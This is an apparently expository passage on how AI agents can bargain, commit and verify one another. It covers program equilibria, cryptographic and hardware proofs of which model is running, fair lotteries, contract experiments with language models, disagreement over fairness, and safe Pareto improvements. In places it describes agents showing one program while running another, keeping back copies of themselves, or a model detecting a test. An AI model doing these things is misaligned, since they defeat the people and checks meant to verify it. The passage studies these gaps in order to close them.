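Two copies are in equilibrium for the same reason as before. For the hot-dog vendors, the rule gives the same division as the coco value, which is $440 and $240 a day.

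This has advantages over programs that enforce one fixed outcome. The rule does not distinguish between the agents, and they can adopt it before they know what they will bargain over. Each agent can also check that the procedure is fair by reading the other's program and seeing that it contains the rule.

But the folk theorem still applies, so a program that gives agent 1 nine tenths of every surplus is just as stable once both agents have submitted it. With Freaky Fairness, the agents bargain over which program to submit instead of the terms of the deal, and they need a reason other than stability to settle on equal shares. Symmetry may be enough when neither agent has the power to insist on something else.

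The baseline is more troubling because the rule starts from security levels, which gives agent 2 the whole surplus if it can scatter the blocks. Kalai and Kalai object that such a baseline ignores whether threats are credible. Their objection is weaker here because a program can commit to carrying out its threat. That commitment makes the outcome more predictable but no fairer. The designers could choose a baseline that leaves out threats if they can agree on one.

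The rule is also as vulnerable to false valuations as any other equal-gains rule. Agent 2 can verify the formula by reading it, but a valuation used in the formula is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

Finally, requiring an exact match makes the proposal as fragile as Tennenholtz's first program. A more tolerant version could accept any program that provably gives its own agent at least a fair share. Differences in comments and variable names would then no longer matter, but the version would still fail when two agents' programs contain different rules and their demands add up to more than the total.

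## Proving which program is running, and binding it to the deal

So far we have assumed that each agent runs the program it shows. In practice, agent 1 could send agent 2 a program that provably does the heavy work whenever the lottery requires it, then run a different one that walks away. Agent 2 can't tell from the file which program controls agent 1's arm. It can look for evidence of which program is running, or make the deal depend on what agent 1 does.

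### Building a successor together

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared the position of two AIs that want to cooperate with that of two companies that want to do the same. If the companies trade, they have to pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some deals because each side has information that the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these costs, but a merged company has more trouble getting its staff to pursue its owners' interests.

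Dai argued that AIs could merge without this drawback by handing everything over to a joint successor. Each would only need to verify, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed combination of their utility functions. This seemed to Dai much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running. Both AIs can watch every part go into the new one, but neither saw the other's past. A later online discussion added that an agent could prove what source code it is running by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watches.

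The same discussion produced a small formal model. Each agent sends the text of a program to a trusted service, which builds one machine to run each distinct text. Each agent then decides whether to hand its resources to its machine, which from then on makes all the agent's moves. In the helping game, both agents submit a program that helps if both have handed over their resources and otherwise refuses. This is stable for the same reason as Tennenholtz's copying programs. But here the service builds the machine from the text it received, so neither agent can show one program and run another.

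For the two robots, the machine could be a controller that draws the lottery and moves both arms. Once the controller operates both arms, agent 1 can't back out if it dislikes the result of the draw.

The argument depends on several premises, and each is open to objection:

- The agents understand what they are building. They could check a controller for two arms line by line, but a successor as capable as they are might be a trained neural network. Watching the training would show them how the network came about, not what it will pursue. A less capable agent could also miss something that its partner slipped in.
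- They hand over everything. Watching the construction doesn't reveal whether agent 1 has kept back some assets or a copy of itself. If both originals have to shut down, each would also prefer the other to go first.
- They have somewhere neutral to build. If agent 1 supplies the chips or the tools, agent 2 has to trust those instead.
- They have agreed on the weights. Joint construction could replace a court, but it doesn't replace bargaining.

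Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. They could all adopt one combined utility function if a trusted third party verified the change. Groups of such minds might keep combining until only two were left, and Dai asked who would then be the third party. Two bargaining agents have this problem from the start unless an outsider is willing to help.

Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one. These premises give limited support for such a broad conclusion, but the idea is more convincing on a smaller scale, where two agents can stay separate and jointly build a device with just enough control to carry out one deal.

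### Proving what a model computed

If nobody watched an agent being built, existing techniques can still provide partial evidence about it.

The method that needs the fewest resources is a cryptographic commitment to the agent's weights, the numbers that define a trained network. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. Once Agent 1 publishes the fingerprint of its weights, it can't pass off different weights as the same model.

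The fingerprint is often a Merkle root. To compute it, agent 1 splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, and repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. It can later prove that a block belongs to the file by revealing the block and one hash from each level, about 20 hashes for a million blocks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that producing one such proof takes 0.007 milliseconds on average. But agent 1 could still publish the fingerprint of one model and run another.

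Hardware attestation ties the fingerprint to a machine. A processor with a protected area hashes the program it loads and signs the result with a key that only the chip holds. Agent 2 checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. This requires suitable hardware but adds little computation, because the chip signs a report instead of proving every step. Agent 2 has to trust that the manufacturer has protected its keys, and that agent 1, which may have the chip in its own building, has not extracted the chip's key. The report also identifies only the program that the chip loaded, not how that program will behave.

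A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that agent 1 knows weights with the published fingerprint, and that these weights turn a given input into a given output. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, designed such a system to catch companies that secretly replace an advertised model with a cheaper one. It works in four steps:

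1. The prover publishes the Merkle root of its weights.
2. It runs the model and commits to the values that each layer passes to the next.
3. It proves separately for each layer that the committed weights turn the layer's input into its output.
4. The verifier checks every proof, and checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

For a model with 32 layers, Wang puts the chance of a false output passing at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI* timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model from Meta's Llama-2 family, and *DiFR* (2025) collects figures from other work:

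| Computation | Time to prove | Proof size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of a small network (width 128) | 94 seconds | 6 KB | Wang |
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million weights | about 14 minutes (projected) | about 83 KB | Wang |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights, with zkLLM | 388 seconds | 183 KB | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama-2, 13 billion weights, with zkLLM | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit | not given | *DiFR* |
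| Llama-2, 7 billion weights, one token, with another system | 2,646 seconds | not given | *DiFR* |

The times were measured on different hardware, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Verifying a proof is much faster than producing one, taking 2.36 seconds for the zkLLM proof in the third row. But an agent may produce thousands of tokens (pieces of words) before it acts. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens from the 13-billion-weight model would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. The 23 days may be too high, because an agent should need to commit to its weights only once. Even so, the most capable agents today are probably much larger than GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and Llama-2, which dates from 2023.

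*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a faster method. The prover commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is larger, at 3.4 MB. The method probably gives less certainty than a proof of the whole computation, because the verifier sees only part of it, and it exposes some of the weights. The robots could avoid most of these drawbacks by putting their promises in a small separate program, such as a list of moves for each result of the lottery, and proving only that this program ran correctly.

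Even a perfect proof leaves several gaps. For example, Agent 1 could run the committed model to produce the proof while another program moves its arm, because proving that one program is running doesn't show that no other program is. It would help if the arm's controller were also attested and accepted only signed commands from the agreed program.

The proof also covers only one input, which agent 1 may have chosen, and doesn't show what the weights will output for the next one. Wang leaves verifying training outside the system's scope. A commitment does at least ensure that the proof uses the same model that agent 2 tested earlier, although the model may have detected the test.

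### Drawing the lottery

To carry out the deal at p = 7/8, the robots need a draw that gives agent 1 the heavy role one time in eight, and neither robot should control it. They can produce one by exchanging messages:

1. Each robot picks a whole number from 0 to 7 at random and attaches a long random string.
2. Each sends the other a hash of the number and string together.
3. Once both have the other's hash, they reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks that the other's match the hash.
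4. They add the two numbers. Agent 1 takes the heavy role if the sum is 0 modulo 8 (that is, 0 or 8), and the light role otherwise.

Without the random strings, either robot could hash all eight numbers and see which one the other had picked. If a robot picks its own number at random, all eight remainders are equally likely whatever the other picks, so each robot can make the draw fair by itself. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, mention cryptographic coin flipping and public sources of randomness as ways to let others check that agents followed an agreed lottery. They also cite Walsh's proposal to use such a sum as the random seed for collective decisions.

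Step 3 is the weak point because one agent has to reveal last. Suppose agent 2 reveals first, so agent 1 knows the result before revealing its own number. If agent 1 has the light role, it reveals its number and gains 1. If it has the heavy role, it would lose 3, so it stays silent and the deal fails. This raises agent 1's expected gain from 1/2 to 7/8 and lowers agent 2's from 1/2 to 0, because agent 2 now never gets the light role and only breaks even in the heavy one.

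The robots can avoid the problem here by having agent 1 reveal first. Agent 2 breaks even in the heavy role, so it gains nothing by staying silent when it draws that role. But this works only if silence ends the talks. If the robots drew again after each silence, agent 2 could stay silent until it got the light role.

More rounds of messages can reduce the advantage but not remove it. Cleve proved in 1986 that in any two-party coin-flipping protocol with r rounds, one party can shift the odds by at least an amount proportional to 1/r. The theorem assumes that if one party quits, the other must still settle on a result, so each party always has a fallback result. At the start, these fallbacks are independent, so for a fair coin they match half the time. By the end they must always match. The chance of a match must therefore jump at some point by an amount on the order of 1/r, and a party that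 quits at the right moment can exploit the jump.

The theorem covers parties that can only exchange messages. The robots could instead use a public source of random numbers that neither controls, or they could penalize quitting. For example, each robot could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if it doesn't reveal its number or do its work. Agent 1 would lose 3 by going through with a bad draw, so a deposit of more than 3 gives it a reason to continue. If agent 2 isn't sure that the goal is worth 3 to agent 1, it can ask for a deposit of slightly more than 6, since agent 1 can't lose more than 6 by taking the heavy role. However, an honest robot can lose its deposit if a message goes missing, and both robots have to trust whoever holds the money.

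### Promises that others can check afterwards

The deposit works because the third party can see whether agent 1 revealed its number and moved its blocks. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such a promise an ex post verifiable commitment, meaning others can detect a breach by observing what the agents did. The promise can be credible if a breach would damage an agent's reputation or a court would enforce a contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think almost any outside enforcement requires promises of this kind, since an enforcer needs to know when to act.

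These promises are about what the arm does and don't depend on how an agent makes its decisions, so agent 2 no longer needs to find any second program agent 1 might have. They also suit people and companies, which have no source code to read.

But the agents can only make credible promises about things that others can observe. Agent 1 might promise to make a private draw and take the heavy role one time in eight. If it then takes the light role, agent 2 can't tell whether it made the draw honestly. With a public lottery, agent 1 promises which blocks it will move after each result, and agent 2 can check that. Agent 2 could similarly promise never to scatter the blocks. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a commitment not to use certain actions "disarmament". A promise to bargain honestly is much harder to check, because an honest agent and a dishonest one could make the same offer.

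Someone also has to impose the penalty, though they may never need to if everyone believes they would. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* with a mediator, a third party that changes the agents' incentives. Two companies each choose whether their negotiating agents will use ordinary language or a structured format. If both choose language, they get 5 and 3. If both choose the structured format, they get 3 and 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises to pay 8 to any company that chooses language when the other does not. This makes language the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

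The result favours the first company, so Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider a mediator that tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both. Each company's expected payoff is then 4. Neither would ignore the recommendation, because it would lose 2 from a mismatch. The robots' lottery isn't self-enforcing, because agent 1 would rather walk away than take the heavy role.

A mediator that aims for the largest total payoff can leave one side worse off. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two parties choose AI models for contract talks, and party 2 can add a tool that shows market prices. Banning the tool raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers party 2's share from 3.90 to 3.85. They also note that decentralised systems often have no authority that could impose payments, which is the same problem as Dai's missing third party.

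### What happens when AI agents can commit

Recent experiments build the missing enforcer into the environment, so they test whether AI agents can make good use of binding promises, not whether anyone could enforce such promises in the real world.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, define a Markov commitment game. At each step, every agent proposes an action, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes. The agents don't need to show each other any source code.

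In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of this game. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but each agent does worse there. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to account for how their proposals affect the other agent's decision to commit. These agents learned to cooperate, while agents trained independently learned to defect. An existing method for learning contracts with payments also ended in defection.

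In another of Zhu and colleagues' games, the agents cannot both gain in a single round. One agent can gain 2 while the other loses 1, and if both try, neither gains. When the agents could make commitments over several rounds, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average gain of 1/2 per round. Similarly, if the robots had eight identical jobs, they could replace the lottery with a schedule in which agent 1 takes the heavy role exactly once.

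In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models write their own contracts. Two players cross a board of red, blue and neutral squares and pay for each step with a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, plus a few for the neutral squares, so they often need each other's chips. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises. Without contracts, the six models broke an average of 32% of their promises, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

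Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into structured data, which the game enforced automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in plain English, and the model judged at each turn whether the agreement covered the proposed move. On boards where each player needed two of the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the structured contract and 46% with the plain-English one.

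The plain-English contracts covered about as many squares as the structured ones, roughly 1.3 per player. This was too few, so the players had to keep trading. But players with plain-English contracts made fewer further offers and often refused trades, saying their contract already covered them. A binding contract can therefore do harm if an agent wrongly believes it is complete.

When one player could reach the goal alone, structured contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. A third kind of contract let the players share the points for finishing. On these unequal boards, its terms were often lopsided, and in 39% of cases only one player was due any points from the other. Each model played only against itself, mostly once per board, so these results are weak evidence of how different models would deal with each other.

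Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with three other ways to sustain cooperation. Each is easy to describe in the helping game, where helping costs an agent 1 and saves the other 3:

- Contract: any agent that refuses to help pays the other 2. Refusing then costs more than helping.
- Mediator: the agents can let a third party move for them under a published rule. It helps on behalf of both if both delegate, and refuses on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.
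- Repetition: the same two agents keep playing, and each stops helping for good once the other refuses. If the chance of another round is δ, helping is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total and refusing is worth 3, so helping pays when δ is at least 1/3.
- Reputation: agents meet new partners each round and can see what those partners did before.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation requires agents to see their partners' earlier partners too. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so experiments are needed to find out what agents will actually do.

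The researchers tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

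| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did better than mediators at first mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest. Selection removed most of this difference. The high scores in the last column therefore come from populations in which few of the less successful models remained, but an agent can't count on meeting only capable partners.

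Glass points out that a mediator commits to a rule that players can opt into, while the judge in his game only carries out the players' written strategies. He suggests adding published strategies to the benchmark, which would help separate the effect of a mediator's commitment from the effect of being able to read the other player's strategy.

Reputation did worst, even though the theory supports all of them. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, and they did worse when they saw more history. This may be a weakness of these models, since people seem to respond better to reputation.

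AI agents also face a problem with reputation that better reasoning would not fix. A bad record only matters if others can recognise the agent that earned it. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a lasting identity. If agent 1 walks away from a bad draw, it could return under another name with no record, but it could not recover a deposit that way.

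## When the two agents hold different standards of fairness

Suppose each agent has verified the other's preferences and can read the program the other is running. They can still fail to make a deal. In the shared computer hour, the efficient outcomes lie on the line u2 = 1 − u1/2, and both agents gain 0 if they don't agree. Agent 1 follows the Nash solution, (1, 1/2), and claims the 30 minutes its job needs. Agent 2 follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (2/3, 2/3), and claims 40 minutes. They have claimed 70 minutes of a 60-minute hour, and each can defend its claim with a list of axioms. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two solutions to illustrate how agents can disagree about fairness even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent. (The robots are luckier, because both solutions pick p = 7/8 for them.)

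### Learning agents with different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train agents separately and give them different standards of fairness. It represents a standard as a welfare function, which scores each outcome for the two agents together. Some claims of fairness fail every reasonable standard. For example, no impartial welfare function favours payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10). In a symmetric game, if both agents can see the same fair coin, all impartial welfare functions recommend tossing it to choose between the efficient outcomes.

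Two standards of fairness really conflict only when the game is asymmetric. In a simple example, two players must pick the same option, and they get nothing if they pick different ones. One option pays the first player 4 and the second player 1, while the other pays each player 2. The first option has the larger total payoff, but the second is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to choose between the options gives the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximizes the product of their average payoffs.

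Stastny and colleagues used two training methods. In one, a version of tit for tat, the agent learns a policy that maximises a given welfare function and punishes a partner that seems to cheat. In the other, LOLA, agents have no explicit welfare function but account for how their partner learns. The researchers then paired agents that had not trained together. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious cooperative outcome, the agents usually cooperated. In two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they did not.

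In the repeated matching game, the tit-for-tat agents had no way to respond to a partner with a different norm, so the mismatch continued. In an asymmetric coin game, they mistook some of their partner's principled moves for cheating and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If an agent sees its partner following a different welfare function from the one it is using, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as cheating. In the matching game, coordination failed only when the two sets had no welfare function in common. But an agent that accepts two welfare functions ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on.

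These were small agents that knew each other's rewards and chose from a short list of norms, so the results are weak evidence about today's language models. The trade-off is more general, because any agent that adopts its partner's standard whenever they disagree gives that partner a reason to hold a self-serving one.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a way to handle honest disagreement about fairness without rewarding exploitation. An agent may accept terms it considers unfair to itself, but only if the other agent also does worse than it would under the terms the first agent considers fair.

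His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma over four rounds. If both players always cooperate, they get 12 each, and if both always defect, they get 8 each. Suppose player 1 considers (12, 12) fair and player 2 considers (11, 13) fair. If player 1 agrees to (11, 13), player 2 profits from its own standard. If they settle on (10, 11) instead, player 2 gets less than the 12 it would have got under player 1's standard, and both still do better than 8. Player 2 can also accept (10, 11), because player 1 gets less than the 11 that player 2 thinks it deserves.

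The agents can produce such an outcome with a lottery. Suppose agent 2 offers (2/3, 2/3) for the computer hour. Agent 1 thinks agent 2 should gain only 1/2, so it accepts with a probability q that satisfies

(2/3)q ≤ 1/2.

So q is at most 3/4, and each agent expects at most 1/2. If agent 2 makes a greedier offer of (1/2, 3/4), agent 1 accepts with probability at most 2/3. Agent 2 still expects at most 1/2, so it gains nothing by exaggerating, and it loses if agent 1 accepts with probability slightly below 2/3.

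The rule needs no common unit of utility, because agent 1 only compares agent 2's gain under one deal with agent 2's gain under another. But agent 1 needs to know agent 2's alternatives. Yudkowsky points out that selling a buyer half as many paperclips at a lower price is no penalty if the buyer can get the same offer from another seller. The rule is also weakened if agent 2 can repeat its offer after a refusal, since two attempts raise the chance of acceptance from 3/4 to 15/16. Agent 1 therefore has to commit to a single draw and to leaving the computer unused if the result is a refusal.

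The obvious objection is that this wastes the computer, which is idle a quarter of the time. Agent 1's expected gain is 1/2, when it could have accepted the offer and gained 2/3, so it gives up 1/6 to influence what agent 2 offers. This makes sense if agent 2 or future partners read agent 1's program before settling on a standard. If agent 2 sincerely believes in its standard and would never change it, agent 1 gets nothing in this deal for the 1/6 it gives up.

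Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested a less wasteful rule under which each agent receives what the other considers fair for it. Agent 1 gets 2/3, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution recommends, and agent 2 gets 1/2, as the Nash solution recommends. Agent 1 uses the computer for 20 minutes and agent 2 for 30, leaving it idle for 10. Rachmilevitch's compromise between the two solutions guarantees them the same amounts. Agent 1 does better than in the lottery, and agent 2 does at least as well.

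Under Armstrong's rule, an agent's standard affects only its partner's payoff. Several people who replied saw this as a weakness, because an agent could adopt a harsh standard out of spite, or threaten to, without lowering its own payoff. Even a tiny penalty for unfairness gives such an agent a reason not to do this.

The penalty also matters when some agents are easy to exploit. Suppose agents meet in pairs to divide one unit. Most consider 1/2 fair, but one in ten is soft and will accept 1/4. An agent that claims 3/4 still gets 1/2 from a fair-minded partner, and it gets 3/4 from a soft one. Every agent therefore has a reason to claim 3/4. But when two agents that claim 3/4 meet, each gets only 1/4 and they waste half the unit. To discourage the claim, fair-minded agents have to reduce the claimant's payoff by some amount c. The claimant's average loss, 0.9c, must be more than its average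 gain from soft partners, 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. A penalty of 0.03 is enough here, but the penalty has to grow with the share of soft agents.

### Nonexploited bargaining

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's idea. Each agent has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. This set can include outcomes in which it exploits the other agent. The agents choose an outcome that is Pareto efficient among those in both fair sets.

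This works only if the two sets overlap. To guarantee that they do, the proof assumes that each agent has at least one response it considers fair, whatever the other agent does. It also assumes that any mixture of two such responses is fair, and that the range of fair responses varies continuously, in a certain sense, with what the other agent does. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a pair of actions that are fair responses to each other. The set of all such pairs is closed and bounded, so it contains an outcome that is best for agent 1 and, among any that tie, best for agent 2. That outcome is efficient within the overlap.

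In one example, helping costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2, and each agent chooses how often to help. If both always help, each gains 1. But each thinks its partner should always help while it helps only 90% of the time, which would give it 1.1 and its partner 0.8. For every unit by which an agent falls short of 1.1, it wants its partner to fall a further 0.1 below 0.8. Agent 1 therefore accepts an outcome when

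u2 ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u1),

and agent 2 applies the same rule with the roles reversed. The best outcome both accept gives each agent 23/30, or about 0.77. Each has asked for a tenth more than an equal share and loses almost a quarter of what it would have had from full cooperation.

In the computer example, with the same penalty rate of 0.1, agent 1 accepts when u2 is at most 1/2 − 0.1(1 − u1), and agent 2 accepts when u1 is at most 2/3 − 0.1(2/3 − u2). The best outcome both accept is about (0.65, 0.46), compared with (2/3, 1/2) under Armstrong's rule.

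The procedure doesn't always select a single outcome. Suppose agent 2 considers any outcome fair as long as agent 2 itself always helps, and agent 1 only objects if agent 2 gains more than agent 1 does. Agent 1 can then help as often or as rarely as it likes, and every one of these outcomes is efficient within the overlap, so the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents reach.

### Improving the outcome without agreeing on what is fair

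The agents could instead leave their disagreement unresolved and reduce the harm it causes. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play a game that, under stated assumptions, leaves each of them at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann published a version in 2017 under the name "surrogate goals", and Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the general theory in 2022.

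A surrogate goal deflects threats towards something harmless. Suppose agent 2 can threaten to scatter the robots' blocks, and agent 1 adopts a new goal of keeping a lamp switched off. Agent 1 gives in to threats about the lamp exactly as often as to threats about the blocks. If the lamp threat is slightly easier to carry out, agent 2 will threaten to switch on the lamp instead. Agent 2 wins the same concessions as before, but if agent 1 refuses and agent 2 carries out its threat, the blocks stay where they are.

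*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that such changes are unusually robust because the agents don't have to agree on a fair deal and neither has to change its demands. For the same reason, a surrogate goal doesn't make the terms fairer, and Agent 2 still benefits from being able to do damage.

### The seaway and its token game

Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for safe Pareto improvements that agents can achieve by making promises, where others can see if a promise is broken. In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, either by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. A country that claims everything while the other claims only the disputed part provokes international outrage and loses 10. So by default, both claim only the disputed part.

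The countries could agree to settle the matter with a token game. Each privately writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They then carry out a lottery over real actions that they have assigned to that result in advance. The payoffs, with country 1's first, are:

| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
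| Country 1 sends its navy, country 2 announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Country 1 announces, country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table has −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4. The countries can get −4 by tossing a fair coin to decide whether both announce or both send navies.) To produce the payoffs (5, 2), both countries claim the whole seaway and a lottery decides which of them uses its navy. Country 1 uses its navy with probability 2/3, and the payoffs are then (8, −1). Otherwise country 2 uses its navy, and the payoffs are (−1, 8).

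If each country writes down what it would have done in the original game, neither can end up worse off. This helps even when both are too optimistic to accept a fixed agreement. If each expects to get 5, no fixed agreement can satisfy both, because the largest total available is 7. The token game still gives 5 to a country that was right to expect it, and it improves the other results, either for both countries or for the one that would have done worse.

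A token game can't settle the dispute over the computer hour. Suppose each agent either insists on its own standard or accepts the other's. If only agent 2 gives way, they reach (1, 1/2), and if only agent 1 does, they reach (2/3, 2/3). Both outcomes are efficient, so a safe Pareto improvement must leave the payoffs in both unchanged. But a formula of the form mv + b that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so the agents still get (0, 0) if both insist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this problem arises whenever two or more different default payoff pairs are efficient. It doesn't arise in the seaway example because claims to the whole seaway make it possible to improve on all four default outcomes.

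The agents can do more if each can credibly reveal what it would have done by default. They can then promise to replace a bad outcome directly and leave the others as they are. In the computer example, they could agree that if they both insist, agent 1 gets 10 minutes and agent 2 gets 20. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such an improvement exists whenever some possible default outcome is inefficient.

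They also ask how hard it is to find improvements of each type:

| Commitment | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up particular actions | Is this proposal a safe Pareto improvement? | Equivalent to graph isomorphism |
| Giving up particular actions | Does any such proposal exist? | NP-complete |
| Token game with lotteries | Does one exist? | Polynomial time |
| Token game without lotteries | Does one exist? | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
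| All players replace default outcomes | Does a replacement exist? | Polynomial time |
| One player replaces its default actions | Does a replacement exist? | NP-hard |

Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it, but most experts think it is easier than the NP-complete problems. Two agents with only a few actions each can try every possibility, so the hard cases matter less to them.

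### Do agents play the same game in the same way?

The argument for the token game assumes that agents ignore strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. It also assumes that agents play games of the same form in the same way, so in the seaway example, a country that would have sent its navy also writes "navy" on the paper.

We should expect this because the formula 0.6v + 2 changes only the zero and unit of each country's utility scale, which are arbitrary. A country that considers only its preferences over the four outcomes and gambles among them has no reason to play differently.

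But the countries may know about the token game long before they play it. If conflict will be less harmful, a government might appoint a more aggressive negotiator, or voters might worry less about electing one. A story from online discussions illustrates this problem. Robbers stop a merchant's caravan. If the guards hand over part of the goods, each side gains 3. If they resist, there is a fight and each side loses 2. In a safe Pareto improvement, the robbers come unarmed and the guards respond as if the robbers were armed. If the guards give in, they trample fewer goods and each side gains 4. If they resist, the caravan keeps everything and gains 9, while the robbers lose 1.

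The change benefits both sides as long as the guards behave as before. But a merchant who knows that the robbers will be unarmed does better by hiring guards who always resist. The robbers then lose 1 instead of gaining 3. If they can show the merchant in advance that they will come armed whatever happens, they do better by refusing the arrangement.

DiGiovanni's agenda suggests two conditions that agents might require of each other to prevent this:

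- Participation independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other had refused the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other would refuse.

Suppose an agent demands 60% because it expects the other to accept the improvement, and it sticks to 60% if the other refuses. This agent meets participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it foreseen the refusal. The merchant's guards could also meet participation independence, because they resist armed and unarmed robbers alike. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition agents need. Both conditions depend on what an agent would have done in other circumstances, and foreknowledge independence seems especially hard to verify because it may depend on how developers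 trained the agent years earlier.

Oesterheld has identified another gap in the argument. A safe Pareto improvement is better for both agents than playing the original game, but it may not be better than every other change they could make. An agent might therefore reject it and hold out for a more favourable arrangement.

### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when agents would choose such improvements for themselves. In their simplest design, each agent submits a program that contains a default strategy and a rule for replacing bad outcomes. The program works as follows:

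1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, play the default strategy.
2. If so, work out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. If both replacement rules pick the same improvement on that outcome, play it. Otherwise, keep the default outcome.

Suppose two assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first time is worth 3 to one assistant's principal and 1 to the other's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree, both principals get 0. If each assistant thinks the other will probably give way, both may insist on the time their own principal prefers and fail to agree. Programs that renegotiate could settle on the third time instead.

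DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by renegotiating, provided it is certain that the other's program won't punish it for doing so. But the agents still have to pick the same improvement, and they may repeat their original disagreement when they try. For the computer hour, agent 1 might want to replace (0, 0) with (1, 1/2) and agent 2 with (2/3, 2/3).

The programs can reduce this problem if each lists a set of improvements it would accept, which may depend on the other program. Both then play an efficient outcome from the overlap between the two sets. Suppose agent 1 accepts anything that gives agent 2 at most 1/2, and agent 2 accepts anything that gives agent 1 at most 2/3. The best outcome in the overlap is (2/3, 1/2), which is Armstrong's answer.

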